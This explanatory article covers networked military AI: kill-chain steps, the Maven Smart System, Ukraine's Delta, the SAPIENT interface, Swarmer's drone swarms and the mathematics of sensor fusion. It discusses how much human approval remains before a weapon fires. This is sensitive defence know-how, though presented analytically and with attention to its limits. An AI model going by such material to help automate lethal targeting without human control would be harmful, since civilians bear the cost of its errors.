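# Networked military AI: how sensors, decision software and armed robots are joined into larger systems

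## What a networked military AI system is

A networked military AI system is a group of sensors, computer programs, people and weapons that exchange data to find targets, decide what to do about them and act on the decision. Artificial intelligence does part of this work, mostly through components that each perform a *narrow function*, meaning one defined job. One program picks out vehicles in video, another matches radar readings to aircraft, and others compare weapons or keep a drone on course. Each component would be of modest use alone. The data links matter because they carry one component's output straight to the next.

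The best-known current example is the Maven Smart System (MSS), a software platform that the US company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), US forces used MSS to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. CSIS puts that at ten times what was possible before the platform existed. Outsiders can hardly check this figure or most of what is published about these systems.

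### One target, step by step

A hypothetical example shows how the parts work. A truck carrying a rocket launcher drives along a road at night, some way behind the front.

A drone films a truck on a road. A computer-vision model, a program trained on labelled images to recognise vehicles, draws a box around the truck in the video and adds a label, usually with a score for how good the match is. This step, called *detection*, does not establish whose truck it is or why it is there.

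Boxes in successive frames are not linked at first. A *tracking* program works out which of them belong to the same object and opens a *track*, the running record of that object's identity, position and movement. The program uses the truck's speed and heading to predict where it should appear next, so it can continue the track when trees hide the truck for a few seconds. If two trucks pass under the trees, the program may swap their labels when they come out.

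Meanwhile a radar aircraft has reported something moving on the road, and a ground station has picked up a radio signal nearby. *Sensor fusion* combines such reports into one estimate of what is where. Before merging the reports, the program has to establish whether they concern the same object. If it gets this wrong, the map shows two trucks as one, or one truck as two.

Next, software *ranks* the *effectors* within reach by criteria that people have set. An effector is whatever acts on the target: a missile, gun, drone, ground robot or jammer. According to CSIS, the user in the Pentagon's public demonstrations of MSS compares options by time to strike, distance and fuel. A family asleep in a house by the road affects such a ranking only if someone has entered the house in the data and given it weight.

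Then an officer with the necessary authority approves or refuses. This step is part of *command and control* (C2), the people, rules and software through which a commander directs forces. In the invented case, no AI performs it. The officer has to weigh the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's aims, but she relies largely on the information that the earlier programs have put on her screen.

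If she approves, the order goes to the chosen effector, say a missile, and its *navigation* software steers it. In the *assessment* step, a sensor then images the road again, and software or an analyst compares the new image with the old one. If the new image shows a burnt-out launcher, the track is closed. If it shows an empty road or the wreck of some other vehicle, the whole sequence starts again.

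### The vocabulary

Soldiers call this sequence the *kill chain*. *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026), an explainer for the news agency AFP, ends the chain at the target's destruction, but it makes more sense to include the check on the result, because the chain may need to run again depending on what the check finds. A *kill web* is a network in which many sensors can serve many weapons, so no fixed chain is needed. The drone's report on the truck might go to a ship, an artillery battery or another drone, depending on which is most suitable. If ten sensors can each serve any of ten weapons, there are a hundred possible pairings, compared with ten if each sensor is tied to its own weapon.

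A *system of systems* is a larger system whose parts can work alone and have separate owners or developers. For example, a drone, a radar aircraft and a missile battery are each useful on their own, but they can be connected into a larger system. A *swarm* is a group of robots that coordinate by exchanging information with each other. A hundred drones that take off together and fly separate programmed routes are not a swarm in this sense, although news reports often call them one.

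A *decision-support system* filters, ranks or recommends while a person formally decides. The Pentagon's 2023 directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2023), defines an *autonomous weapon system* as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that officials had dropped the word "human" before "operator" but still defined an operator as a person. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) points out that the definition remains in dispute. The directive applies only to weapon systems, so on a plain reading, software that only recommends would seem to escape its reviews, even where every strike depends on the recommendation.

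People also classify these systems by the human's role. A person *in the loop* must approve each action, a person *on the loop* can only interrupt it, and a person *out of the loop* has no part in it. The reference entry *Warfare* (2026) treats the line between "on" and "out" as a matter of degree and gives the example of a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in a given area. It classes the gun as out of the loop, even though the commander can switch it off, because the gun both selects and engages targets, and reacts far faster than a person watching it. The US policy definition of autonomous weapons also includes those that operators can override.

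The Pentagon may be moving along this scale. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report from June 2026, a revised targeting doctrine says that humans currently initiate actions, and envisions systems in which AI initiates them while humans monitor. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. How much human control this guarantees depends on which decisions count as critical. In a network, the label "in the loop" also applies to a single step rather than the whole system. The officer in the truck case was in the loop for approval, but not for detection, tracking, fusion or ranking.

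### How narrow parts gain wide influence

None of those steps required a machine with broad abilities. The system's reach comes from passing each step's output to the next, so a program that only labels shapes helps determine where a missile goes. Because the ranking program receives a track but never the video, it cannot account for a doubtful first detection unless the track includes that uncertainty.

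Many users can also share one picture. *Using the War Room Process To Explore Network-Centric Warfare* (Sinex, Lilly and Harlow, 2000) describes a US Navy scheme that pools radar data from several ships, so that one ship can prepare to shoot at a missile still below its own horizon. This gives the ship more warning time without a better radar. MSS does something similar on land and on a larger scale. US Central Command's installation drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS, which cites Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Mistakes spread the same way, so a wrong label on the truck appears on every screen at once.

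The system's actions change what its sensors pick up next. A drone that follows a truck leaves another road unwatched. A strike on the truck scatters the vehicles behind it, and their movements and radio calls produce new detections. After a few rounds, the system's own actions have partly shaped the data it works on. A ranking program then affects what the detector finds an hour later, although nobody designed either of them to work that way.

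The clearest public measure of the combined effect is the number of staff needed. An assessment that CSIS quotes found that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using MSS in exercises in 2023 and 2024, matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Because this compares exercises with a war, it is better evidence of saved labour than of equally good targeting.

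Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are a partial exception to the claim that every part is narrow, because they have more general abilities than a vehicle detector. The AI company Anthropic has so far supplied the model in MSS. Language models can look for patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts develop courses of action, according to Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven, whom CSIS cites from Manson's book. The models still depend on other components for facts about the battlefield. But because one model can do several jobs, it may introduce the same fault at several steps, which a vehicle detector cannot do.

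### From SAGE to CJADC2

The arrangement is much older than machine learning. After the Soviet atomic test of 1949, a US Air Force committee under the physicist George Valley concluded that bombers could avoid the country's widely spaced radars by flying low. Placing more radars closer together would close the gaps, but only if something could combine their reports in real time. In September 1950, a radar in Massachusetts picked up a passing aircraft and sent the signal over a telephone line to an experimental computer, Whirlwind, which displayed the result on its monitor.

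The Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE, grew from this. The sequence MIT Lincoln Laboratory describes is very close to the truck case. Radars detected aircraft and sent the data by telephone line to a direction centre. A computer there turned the data into tracks, alerted air bases and missile batteries, and sent updated positions to guide fighters to their targets. The fighter crews reported the outcome, and the centre used their reports to decide whether another interception was needed. At full deployment in 1963, SAGE had hundreds of radars, three combat centres and 24 direction centres, each with more than 100 operator stations. The Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* notes that by then the main threat had shifted from aircraft to missiles, which made the value of the whole network questionable.

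Soviet theorists of the 1970s and 1980s applied the combination that SAGE had used to defend a continent against bombers to deep attack on land. They called it the *reconnaissance-strike complex*, which *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs*, a study by the Washington think tank CSBA, explains as the integration of precision missiles, wide-area sensors and automated command and control. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, claimed in 1984 that such developments could make conventional weapons at least ten times more destructive. Adamsky's chapter *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution* shows that Soviet writers expected much of the gain to come from speed, because they thought automated information processing could shorten the time from detection to destruction. Adamsky judges that they understood the change better than Western officers did but never put their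 ideas into practice. According to the foreword to a 1992 Pentagon assessment, which CSBA republished, the Americans were laying the technical groundwork while the Soviets thought about its consequences.

In 1998 Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka set out an American theory, *network-centric warfare*, in an article in the US Naval Institute's *Proceedings*. They wanted the military to shift its attention from individual platforms, such as ships and aircraft, to the network. The Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation, which Cebrowski later directed, explained the reasoning in a booklet, *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare*. By this reasoning, a well-networked force shares more information, which improves the information and gives everyone a common awareness of the situation. Units can then coordinate themselves without waiting for orders, and all this greatly increases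 their effectiveness. The office called these tenets a working hypothesis, although its director wrote in the same booklet that the networked whole was clearly greater than the sum of its parts.

Doubts about such systems arose early. Cebrowski and Garstka held that the lower levels of command and control had to be automatic to be fast enough, but Sinex and colleagues record the worry that this automation could lead to firing on the wrong target. In a 1998 naval war game, players largely agreed that machines would make many decisions on weapons release. They also found that a force could act too fast, since an enemy who felt cornered might turn to weapons of mass destruction. In *War Isn't A Rational Business*, a reply to Cebrowski and Garstka, the Marine colonel Hammes criticised them for basing their forecast of battlefield dominance on business studies. The criticism seems fair, because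 a retailer's rivals do not jam its stock-control computers or attack its warehouses.

Machine learning entered these systems with Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to help analysts who had more drone video than they could watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main contractor. Maven's first function was detection, and later functions were added around it. Pigman describes how it grew from a narrow experiment in searching footage into a system for targeting and managing battles.

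MSS is now a core part of *Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (CJADC2), the US aim of linking sensors and forces across services and allies. The Pentagon has pursued versions of it since 2019, and its digital and AI office describes it as a series of interconnected capabilities. CSIS reports that in April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide the effort and had not set concrete goals for tracking progress.

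### The state of the evidence

Much of the information needed to settle arguments about these systems is secret, and even unclassified documents can be unavailable to the public. According to NDTV, the newest public edition of US targeting doctrine dates from 2018, although the Pentagon has revised it at least twice since. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Pigman how Maven had performed against Iran. He wrote that one could assume it had played a central role, which is reasonable but still a guess.

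Most of the available figures come from officials and vendors. The CSIS explainer is among the fullest public accounts of MSS, and it relies in part on unpublished Palantir documents. Its estimate of roughly 80,000 users extrapolates from a reported 20,000 in May 2025, using Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. CSIS also reports an unnamed official's statement that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, but doesn't explain which task was timed. Sources disagree even on simple dates. CSIS says Palantir joined Maven shortly after Google left in 2018, while Pigman says it joined in 2024. Counts of targets struck also don't measure accuracy. The first day's total in Iran included a school, according to media reports that Pigman cites.

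Other kinds of evidence have other weaknesses. Design documents describe what engineers intend, usually with every link working. Mathematical models give exact answers, but only about situations simple enough to calculate. Experiments with volunteers can isolate a cause, but the volunteers are not in combat. Players' choices in a war game depend partly on the rules its designers wrote. Field trials test real equipment, but the opposing side has usually agreed to the schedule. Reports from actual wars come through people with reasons to boast or conceal, and almost never include a comparison with the same campaign fought without AI. Accident investigators often obtain logs and testimony that journalists cannot, but only for cases that went badly enough to investigate, so their findings explain failures without showing how often they happen. Contracts record prices and promises, and laws and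 directives set out what operators should do, but other evidence is needed to find out whether operators comply.

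## Design documents: how sensors, software and weapons are joined

Published designs join sensors, software and weapons in one of two ways. In a *shared platform*, every sensor and user connects to one body of data, and people work on it with a common set of tools. The Maven Smart System is the leading example. In a *peer network*, machines exchange data directly and divide the work among themselves. The Ukrainian company Swarmer sells software that turns drones into a peer network.

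Most public knowledge of these systems comes from specifications, vendors' demonstrations and officials' testimony. These sources can show what each part sends to the others and at which step a person has to act, but not how well the system performs in use, because specifications contain no error rates from the field and vendors choose the scenarios for their demonstrations.

### Maven Smart System, layer by layer

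MSS relies on other software to find targets. CSIS describes Maven as the wider Pentagon programme, which includes software that recognises targets in imagery, and MSS as the platform that displays the results alongside other information. The bottom layer is a set of *data feeds*: drone video, satellite radar images, ground radar, intercepted signals and written documents. Industry sources told CSIS that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, now has significantly more than the 179 feeds it had in 2024.

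Many of the feeds arrive in formats that their makers designed separately. Before MSS, analysts sometimes worked from printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, said in March 2026 that people used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering the data and 3 per cent analysing it. He was recalling these figures from memory, but they explain why the next layer matters so much.

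That layer translates the feeds into common objects. Palantir calls it the *ontology*, a list of the kinds of thing the system can represent, such as a vehicle, a unit or an airfield, with their possible properties and the links between them. In the truck example, the drone's box, the radar return and the radio signal would all become reports attached to one object, and a user who clicked on the truck would see all three. According to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025), officers using NATO's version can look up a friendly unit's supplies, targeting data on an adversary or social-media reports of unrest without searching several incompatible databases. They can also change their own displays or add other companies' tools while everyone works from the same data. AFCEA, an association for military communications, reported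 that NATO had picked ten prototypes of such tools from 425 applications.

Breaking Defense calls this common foundation "ground truth", but the term overstates its reliability, because a wrong label spreads easily. The ontology also limits the later layers, because nobody can enter a fact that it has no field for.

Computer-vision models then process the imagery to produce *detections*, possible targets that appear in yellow boxes on the user's screen. According to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, an item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, blue outlines on the map mark friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones. The models also highlight significant changes in the location of objects, such as a build-up of equipment, which can indicate a new base. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes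 one of the detection tools, which searches satellite images for classes of object such as missile launchers, towed guns, radars and ships. After a satellite passes over and an algorithm processes the image, the detections appear in MSS for the whole staff in real time.

Analysts then validate the labels. Since everyone receives the satellite detections as soon as the algorithm finishes, an officer may well see one before an analyst has checked it. CSIS reports that MSS makes validation quick and straightforward, and concludes that the platform can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Documentation and demonstrations can show how the interface works, but they can't support this conclusion about performance, because an analyst presses the same button whether or not they have checked the label carefully.

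For the *ranking*, MSS adds the locations, capabilities and constraints of friendly forces and information on civilian populations. An algorithm can then propose and rank the aircraft, guns or missiles for a strike. In its account, CSIS does not give the weights of the criteria or say whether the presence of civilians lowers an option's rank or is only shown on the map. The user selects an option, *orders* the strike from the same screen and *assesses* its effects through the same surveillance feeds. This is convenient, but if the assessment starts from the original label, the user may confirm that a vehicle burned without checking again whether it was the right one.

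### What moved into one system

Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's digital and AI office, said in March 2026 that finding a target, choosing a course of action and carrying it out had once taken "about eight or nine systems", with people "literally moving detections left and right". His *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), given to Congress in May, describes analysts "swiveling between eight disconnected screens". By September he was citing "six, eight, ten" systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). The number varies between these statements, and none of them lists the systems. A 2024 report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, describes the work in more detail. In a passage quoted in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*,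 soldiers collect data, process it, seek permission, match munitions and grant permission, all by hand.

So MSS mainly removed the copying between steps. This saves time and prevents typing errors, but it also removes some accidental checks, since a sergeant copying a grid reference from one screen to another might notice that it lies in the middle of a town. The time saved is hard to estimate. In testimony, Stanley credits the Pentagon's data systems with cutting targeting timelines "from days into seconds" and, a page later, with cutting the time to synchronise targeting "from weeks to hours", but defines neither measure. Stanley also puts the number of users at over 50,000, so CSIS's extrapolated 80,000 looks high.

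### The language-model layer

MSS uses language models through another Palantir product, the Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP). Citing unpublished company documents, CSIS names three AIP tools. Maven Threads analyses documents that a user uploads. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants with access to an organisation's own information and tools. Maven Logic lets people who don't write code build and release functions that run on a language model. Another feature helps staff work out which intelligence they may share with allies, and includes a policy library that runs on a language model.

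In a 2023 Palantir demonstration, an analyst typed questions about the battlefield in ordinary English, received information and proposed courses of action, and advanced parts of the plan from the same window. The scenario was fictional, and the features were still planned. A Palantir blog post of March 2026, which CSIS summarises, goes further. In one example, another company's AI fed its detections into MSS, and users could question an AIP agent about them. In another, an agent took detections from drone sensors and recommended next steps.

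This puts the language model between the detections and the person who decides. An analyst can compare a yellow box with the picture underneath it in a second or two, but properly checking a summary of thousands of detections would mean redoing much of the reading. Officials told Breaking Defense that users went through 20 billion tokens, or fragments of words, a day during the air war against Iran, but that figure doesn't show how many of the answers were right.

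### From approval to firing

The defence-information company Janes has published the most detailed public account of how far the last steps before firing can run without people. Rozouvan (2026), in *Special Report*, spoke to Palantir representatives in May 2026 and understood that, once an operator approves a target, the system can connect the sensor to the weapon's firing circuit by itself. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved the targeting information and passed it on from a phone or tablet. In an aircraft example given by one representative, the platform sends a message to the aircraft's fire-control computer over Link 16, NATO's standard tactical data link, and the pilot only has to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's UK defence business, said that a human stays in the loop, but that the system adapts to how far a military "wants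 to automate targeting", within the law. Rozouvan also understood that some European militaries are further along than others.

All this rests on the vendor's word. Palantir says its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans select and approve targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, promising that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot and when. The Janes account is compatible with both statements, although humans decide "when" only in a loose sense if an approval on a tablet sets off everything that follows. In the aircraft example, the approver and the pilot both still have to act. If an uncrewed aircraft replaced the crewed one, the pilot's step could disappear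 without any change to the platform. The customer therefore chooses the number of human steps, which cannot be determined from the architecture alone.

### Delta, a platform built by a state

Ukraine's Delta is a platform too, but the defence ministry owns and develops it. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* traces it to 2016, when a volunteer group, Aerorozvidka, began building a digital map for soldiers in Donbas. The ministry took it over in 2023. State ownership brought the usual difficulty hiring software engineers, but CSIS found that development has gone faster than under the volunteers alone.

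The map, Delta Monitor, is still the core. Each enemy object on it has a classification, an image and information about its source, so a soldier who doubts a marker can contact the person who put it there. This is a simple way to preserve information about how uncertain a detection is, but it works only if that person answers.

Other modules were added around the map as wartime needs arose. Mission Control is a spreadsheet-like tool where drone crews enter the time, place and purpose of each flight so that they don't jam one another or compete for radio frequencies. UA DroneID distinguishes friendly drones from hostile ones. Vezha streams drone video and helps crews classify what it shows. Avengers, an AI program, finds equipment in thousands of video streams at once. The ministry said Avengers made about 12,000 detections a week and could tell decoys from real targets, but CSIS gives no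 false-alarm rate.

Around the end of 2024, when CSIS's study was written, Delta's developers were still working on software to manage the whole sequence from reconnaissance to confirmed destruction. Delta now has a Target Hub, which units use to assign and exchange targets on the map, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Delta Combat System May Be Exported to NATO Ally*. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI war room just got real* (2025) reported that by August 2025 Delta was spreading across the entire military and could identify Russian equipment in real time. Delta thus gained much the same functions as MSS in the opposite order, since Maven began with detection and added the map and planning tools later.

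Ukraine controls Delta's software but depends on foreign infrastructure to use it. Delta's data sit on servers in other countries, which protects them from Russian missiles, and troops at the front reach them through Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. Delta has also not replaced Kropyva, a separate Ukrainian system that first became popular with artillery units. The two share data but were not fully integrated as of CSIS's study.

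### SAPIENT and open interfaces

Engineers usually have to write a separate translator for each new sensor they connect to a platform. An *open interface* replaces these translators with a published message format that any maker can use. SAPIENT (Sensing for Asset Protection with Integrated Electronic Networked Technology), from the UK Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, Dstl, is a well-documented military example. The ministry has adopted it as its standard for defence against drones, and NATO plans to base a recommendation on it. The British Standards Institution now publishes the specification. *SAPIENT Interface Control Document* (Marshall, Faulkner and Mann, 2023), an earlier version, shows message by message how the interface works.

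A sensor or effector that joins the network is an *edge node*. It first sends a registration message, which lists what it can detect, track or classify, what errors to expect and which tasks it can accept. It then sends regular status reports, and a detection report whenever it finds something. A central *fusion node* combines the detections into tracks, alerts the operator and sends tasks to the edge nodes, which confirm or decline them.

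sUAS News' *From UK prototype to Nato standard* (2026) gives an example. The fusion node sends a coordinate to a camera, which interrupts its wide scan, inspects the spot and then resumes scanning. A task can also change how sensitive a sensor is. If one sector produces too many false alarms, the fusion node can turn the sensor there down. This spares the operator, but a less sensitive sensor will generally miss more real intruders, and the software makes the exchange without anyone approving it.

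The design keeps messages small by having each edge node analyse its own raw data and transmit only the result, which is one of the key principles in Dstl's *SAPIENT Proto Files*. The designers replaced a text format with a binary one in 2023 and expected this to shrink messages by about another 60 per cent.

In a demonstration that sUAS News describes in glowing terms, mock attackers tampered with several sensors along a fence, and the fusion node directed the remaining cameras and radars to cover the gap. At one NATO exercise, 31 sensor nodes from different vendors connected to 13 decision-making modules. These are good results for an interface, but they show only that the components' messages are compatible, not that the object in a message is really a drone. A free test tool from Dstl checks the same compatibility for a single component. According to the UK government's guidance, *SAPIENT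 networked autonomous sensing*, the standard defines what information the components exchange but not how they operate internally, which protects the makers' trade secrets. So when two sensors disagree, the fusion software may have to rely mostly on the error figures each maker declared, unless the buyer has tested the sensors.

The standard also leaves the degree of human control open. Marshall and colleagues expected software to generate most tasks, and they provided a way for an operator to override it in cases such as the control of an effector, where a person in the loop "may be necessary". A SAPIENT system can therefore require human approval before anything fires, but that passage does not make approval mandatory.

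### Swarmer's peer network

SAPIENT's open interface lets anyone connect, but everything still passes through a centre. Swarmer's design has no centre. Its chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, told Kryzhanivska (2026, *Drone warfare in Ukraine*) that every member of a swarm knows everything about all the others and can make decisions independently, without a leader or a single point of failure. This definition is stricter than the usual one. It excludes a group of drones that exchange data but follow one lead aircraft, which most writers would call a swarm.

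The operator sets an area, the kinds of target to look for and the priorities among them. The drones then share data continuously and recalculate their positions and roles. If one crashes or fails, the others redistribute its work or approach the target from different angles. According to Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming*, they can also exchange targets, choose the drone with a suitable payload and film the damage. In the truck case, the drones would carry out nearly the whole kill chain themselves. A drone with only a camera might find the launcher and pass its position to an armed drone. If that one were shot down, another armed drone would take over the attack, and the camera drone would check the result.

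Kupriienko's interviews don't explain how the system chooses between two drones that have selected the same target, or how long a drone can be silent before the others treat it as lost. Radio messages can arrive late or not at all, so the drones will sometimes have different information, and whether their task assignments remain consistent depends on the algorithm.

Kupriienko puts the maximum size of a swarm at 690 drones, split into groups by function, but the company's recent work on small drones started with groups of ten or more. Swarmer's technology has reportedly been used in more than 100,000 combat missions, though not all of them may have been flown by swarms. Kupriienko says that cooperative autonomy is not yet widespread.

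### Platform and peer network compared

A platform's weak points are its centre and the links to it. Stanley told Congress that Iranian drones and missiles hit commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the 2026 war, although he did not say that MSS depended on them. The Pentagon plans to spread its computing over three tiers, from national centres of more than 100 megawatts down to portable units of up to one megawatt that can work without an outside connection. It has also begun to install smaller MSS-linked nodes with forward units. Ukraine responded to the same weakness by moving the servers abroad.

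A peer network has no centre for an enemy to hit, and losing one drone does not disable the others. But every drone runs the same software, so a programming error or a badly trained detector would be present in all of them. "No single point of failure" is therefore a fair description of how a swarm copes with losses, but not of how it copes with faults that the drones share.

SAPIENT's sensors send summaries because collecting raw video takes a great deal of bandwidth. In a swarm that fits Kupriienko's definition, the messages are short, but their number grows roughly with the square of the number of drones. If each of ten drones sends updates to the other nine, each round takes 90 one-way updates. For 690 drones the figure is 475,410, whereas a central node would need only 690 reports. Broadcasting helps because one transmission can reach many drones, but broadcasts compete for the same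 frequencies. Splitting the swarm into groups that share full data only internally would also help, but each drone would then have less data on the other groups.

When links fail, the operator's information goes out of date. Under the 2023 SAPIENT specification, a disconnected sensor tries to reconnect every ten seconds and may have to register again after a long gap. It might keep detecting things in the meantime, but the operator won't hear about them. Swarmer says that its drones can complete a mission with limited communication and without GPS, so they cope better with losing contact with the operator than with each other. If jamming cut a swarm in two, each half might treat the other as destroyed and take over its tasks, and both could then attack the same target. Swarmer announced in April 2026 that it would build jam-resistant radios from another Ukrainian firm, HIMERA, into its next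 generation of software, which suggests that it takes the problem seriously.

Platforms and swarms differ most in where a person can intervene. On a platform, an analyst can reject a label, an officer can refuse a strike and a pilot can hold fire, as long as the customer has kept those steps. People control a swarm mostly before launch. Kupriienko says that one operator can supervise the whole mission. But he also says that, although a person can step in when a single drone goes wrong, with a swarm "intervention becomes impossible". He compares the operator's task to setting a *kill box*, an area in which forces may attack freely, and holds that whoever assigns the task must make sure that no civilians are there, as with rocket artillery. The comparison with artillery is only partly convincing, because rockets land soon after someone has checked the area, while drones that search it for half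 an hour may find people who arrived after the check.

The designs can also be combined. At a NATO exercise in 2024, Ukraine's navy used Delta to coordinate more than fifty uncrewed craft, and Stanley's office is developing a semi-autonomous swarm. An officer who approves a missile strike on a platform approves one target, but if the order goes to a swarm instead, the same approval covers anything the drones find in the area that matches the description they were given.

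## Mathematical models: what combining sources and machines gains and loses

Shared platforms and peer networks are both based on the idea that several sensors or machines do better together than one does alone. Fairly simple mathematics shows when this is true and how large the gain can be. The results are exact, but they depend on assumptions. The most important is that errors are independent, which the design of a network tends to violate. All the worked examples use invented round numbers and describe no real sensor or weapon.

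### Fusing several reports

Suppose a radar and a drone each estimate how far along a road a truck is, and each estimate has some random error. Engineers describe the typical size of the error by its *standard deviation*. With the usual bell-shaped spread, about two estimates in three lie within one standard deviation of the truth. The square of the standard deviation is the *variance*, σ². If the radar reports position x₁ with variance σ₁², the drone reports x₂ with variance σ₂², and the two errors are independent, the best combined estimate is a weighted average:

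x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

The variance of the result follows from

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²

This is *inverse-variance weighting*, which gives the more precise source more weight. If the radar has an error of 10 m and the drone 20 m, the variances are 100 and 400. The radar gets 80 per cent of the weight, and the combined error is about 9 m, so even a poor sensor helps a little. Four independent sensors with an error of 10 m each reduce the combined error to 5 m, because the error is divided by the square root of the number of reports.

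Now suppose that only one sensor saw the truck, with an error of 10 m, and that four nodes in the network relayed its report. A fusion program that treats these as four independent reports will calculate an error of 5 m, a mistake known as *double counting*. The real error is still 10 m, because all four reports repeat the same measurement.

Two computers can understate the error in an estimate just by sending it back and forth. Li (2026), in *State Estimation*, works through a case in which both start with the same estimate and take turns sending their current version to the other, which fuses it as if it were new. The stated variance falls to a half of the original, then a third, a fifth, an eighth and a thirteenth, and continues towards zero. After five messages, an error of 10 m would be displayed as less than 3 m. Li compares this to the way a rumour becomes "true" in society. *Distributed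 Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026), a paper on satellites that track moving targets together, calls the problem "rumor propagation".

The false precision also makes a tracking program give too little weight to its next measurement. If the existing estimate and a fresh one both have an error of 10 m, each should get half the weight. A program that wrongly puts the error of its existing estimate at 5 m gives the fresh one only a fifth, so its estimate is slow to follow when the truck turns off the road. *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) simulated something similar. A car and a lorry tracked a van as it approached a junction, and they exchanged their estimates. Fusion that ignored the information those estimates had in common did fairly well at first, but it became overconfident and overshot when the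 van turned. This was a single simulated run, though the paper describes the result as typical. *Harmonic Mean Density Fusion in Distributed Tracking* (2024) simulated ten nodes, each passing estimates on to others. Averaged over 50,000 runs, fusion that ignored double counting again produced badly wrong error figures.

Forsling and colleagues point out that two trackers can make related errors even if they never exchange a message, because the target's unpredictable movements affect both. If both assume that the truck will keep a steady speed, both will place it too far ahead when it brakes. Sensors that interfere with each other can also have related errors.

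### The cautious remedy

If the information shared by two estimates is known exactly, the network can subtract it when combining them. For estimates with variances σ₁² and σ₂² that share a report with variance σ₀², the combined variance σ² is given by 1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² − 1/σ₀². This requires a record of where each piece of information came from, which Forsling and colleagues consider generally impossible to maintain in a large network where information flows in arbitrary directions. A program could also rebuild each track from its entire history of measurements, but this takes a lot of computing.

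*Covariance intersection* is a method for cases where nobody knows how much two estimates share. It replaces the sum with a weighted average:

1/σ² = w/σ₁² + (1 − w)/σ₂², where w lies between 0 and 1

The weights always add up to one, so the formula can't count the same information twice. With a weight of a quarter for each of the four relayed reports, it gives a variance of 100 and so the correct error of 10 m. Forsling and colleagues prove that the method never understates the error when it combines two estimates, however closely related, provided that neither understated its own error. The method can't correct for a sensor whose maker has exaggerated its precision.

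The drawback of covariance intersection is that it can overstate the error. If the four reports had come from independent sensors, the correct error would have been 5 m, but the method would still give 10 m. For a single number, such as a distance along a road, the result is at best as precise as the better of the two estimates. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) attributes the gap to not knowing the correlation, and presents it as a reason to measure the correlation.

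Covariance intersection does better when sensors have different strengths. Suppose one radar is accurate to 10 m in distance but only to 100 m sideways, and a second, identical radar views the same truck at a right angle to the first. Covariance intersection gives an error of about 14 m in both directions, compared with about 10 m if the two radars are known to be independent. So a commander who places sensors at different angles gets most of the benefit of combining them, even with this cautious formula. Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues prove in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that the method gives the best possible bound for two estimates when nothing is known about their correlation, though not necessarily for three or more. Li also describes a split version, which gives up less precision by separately handling the parts of the error known to be independent.

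None of these formulas can detect an error that all the sensors share. If every sensor uses a map that is 50 m off, adding sensors reduces the stated error but leaves the position 50 m off. The formulas also assume that the reports concern the same object. If a program fuses reports on two trucks 200 m apart, and each report has an error of 10 m, it will show one truck halfway between them, 100 m from either real truck, with a stated error of 7 m.

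### Searching for rare targets

Locating an object does not establish what it is, and the number of harmless objects matters a great deal when identifying targets. Suppose a detector examines 100,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets. It flags 95 per cent of the real targets (its *sensitivity*) and mistakenly flags 5 per cent of the other objects (its *false-alarm rate*). People might well call this detector 95 per cent accurate.

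It flags 95 of the 100 real targets. It also flags 5 per cent of the other 99,900 objects, which makes 4,995 false alerts. Only 95 of the 5,090 alerts are true, or 1.9 per cent. In general, if a share p of all objects are real targets, s is the sensitivity and f is the false-alarm rate, then

share of alerts that are true = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

The share p is the *base rate*. If the commander already has good reason to search a small area where one object in ten is a real target, the same detector's alerts are right 68 per cent of the time. An accuracy figure is therefore of little use for judging how far to trust an alert without the base rate.

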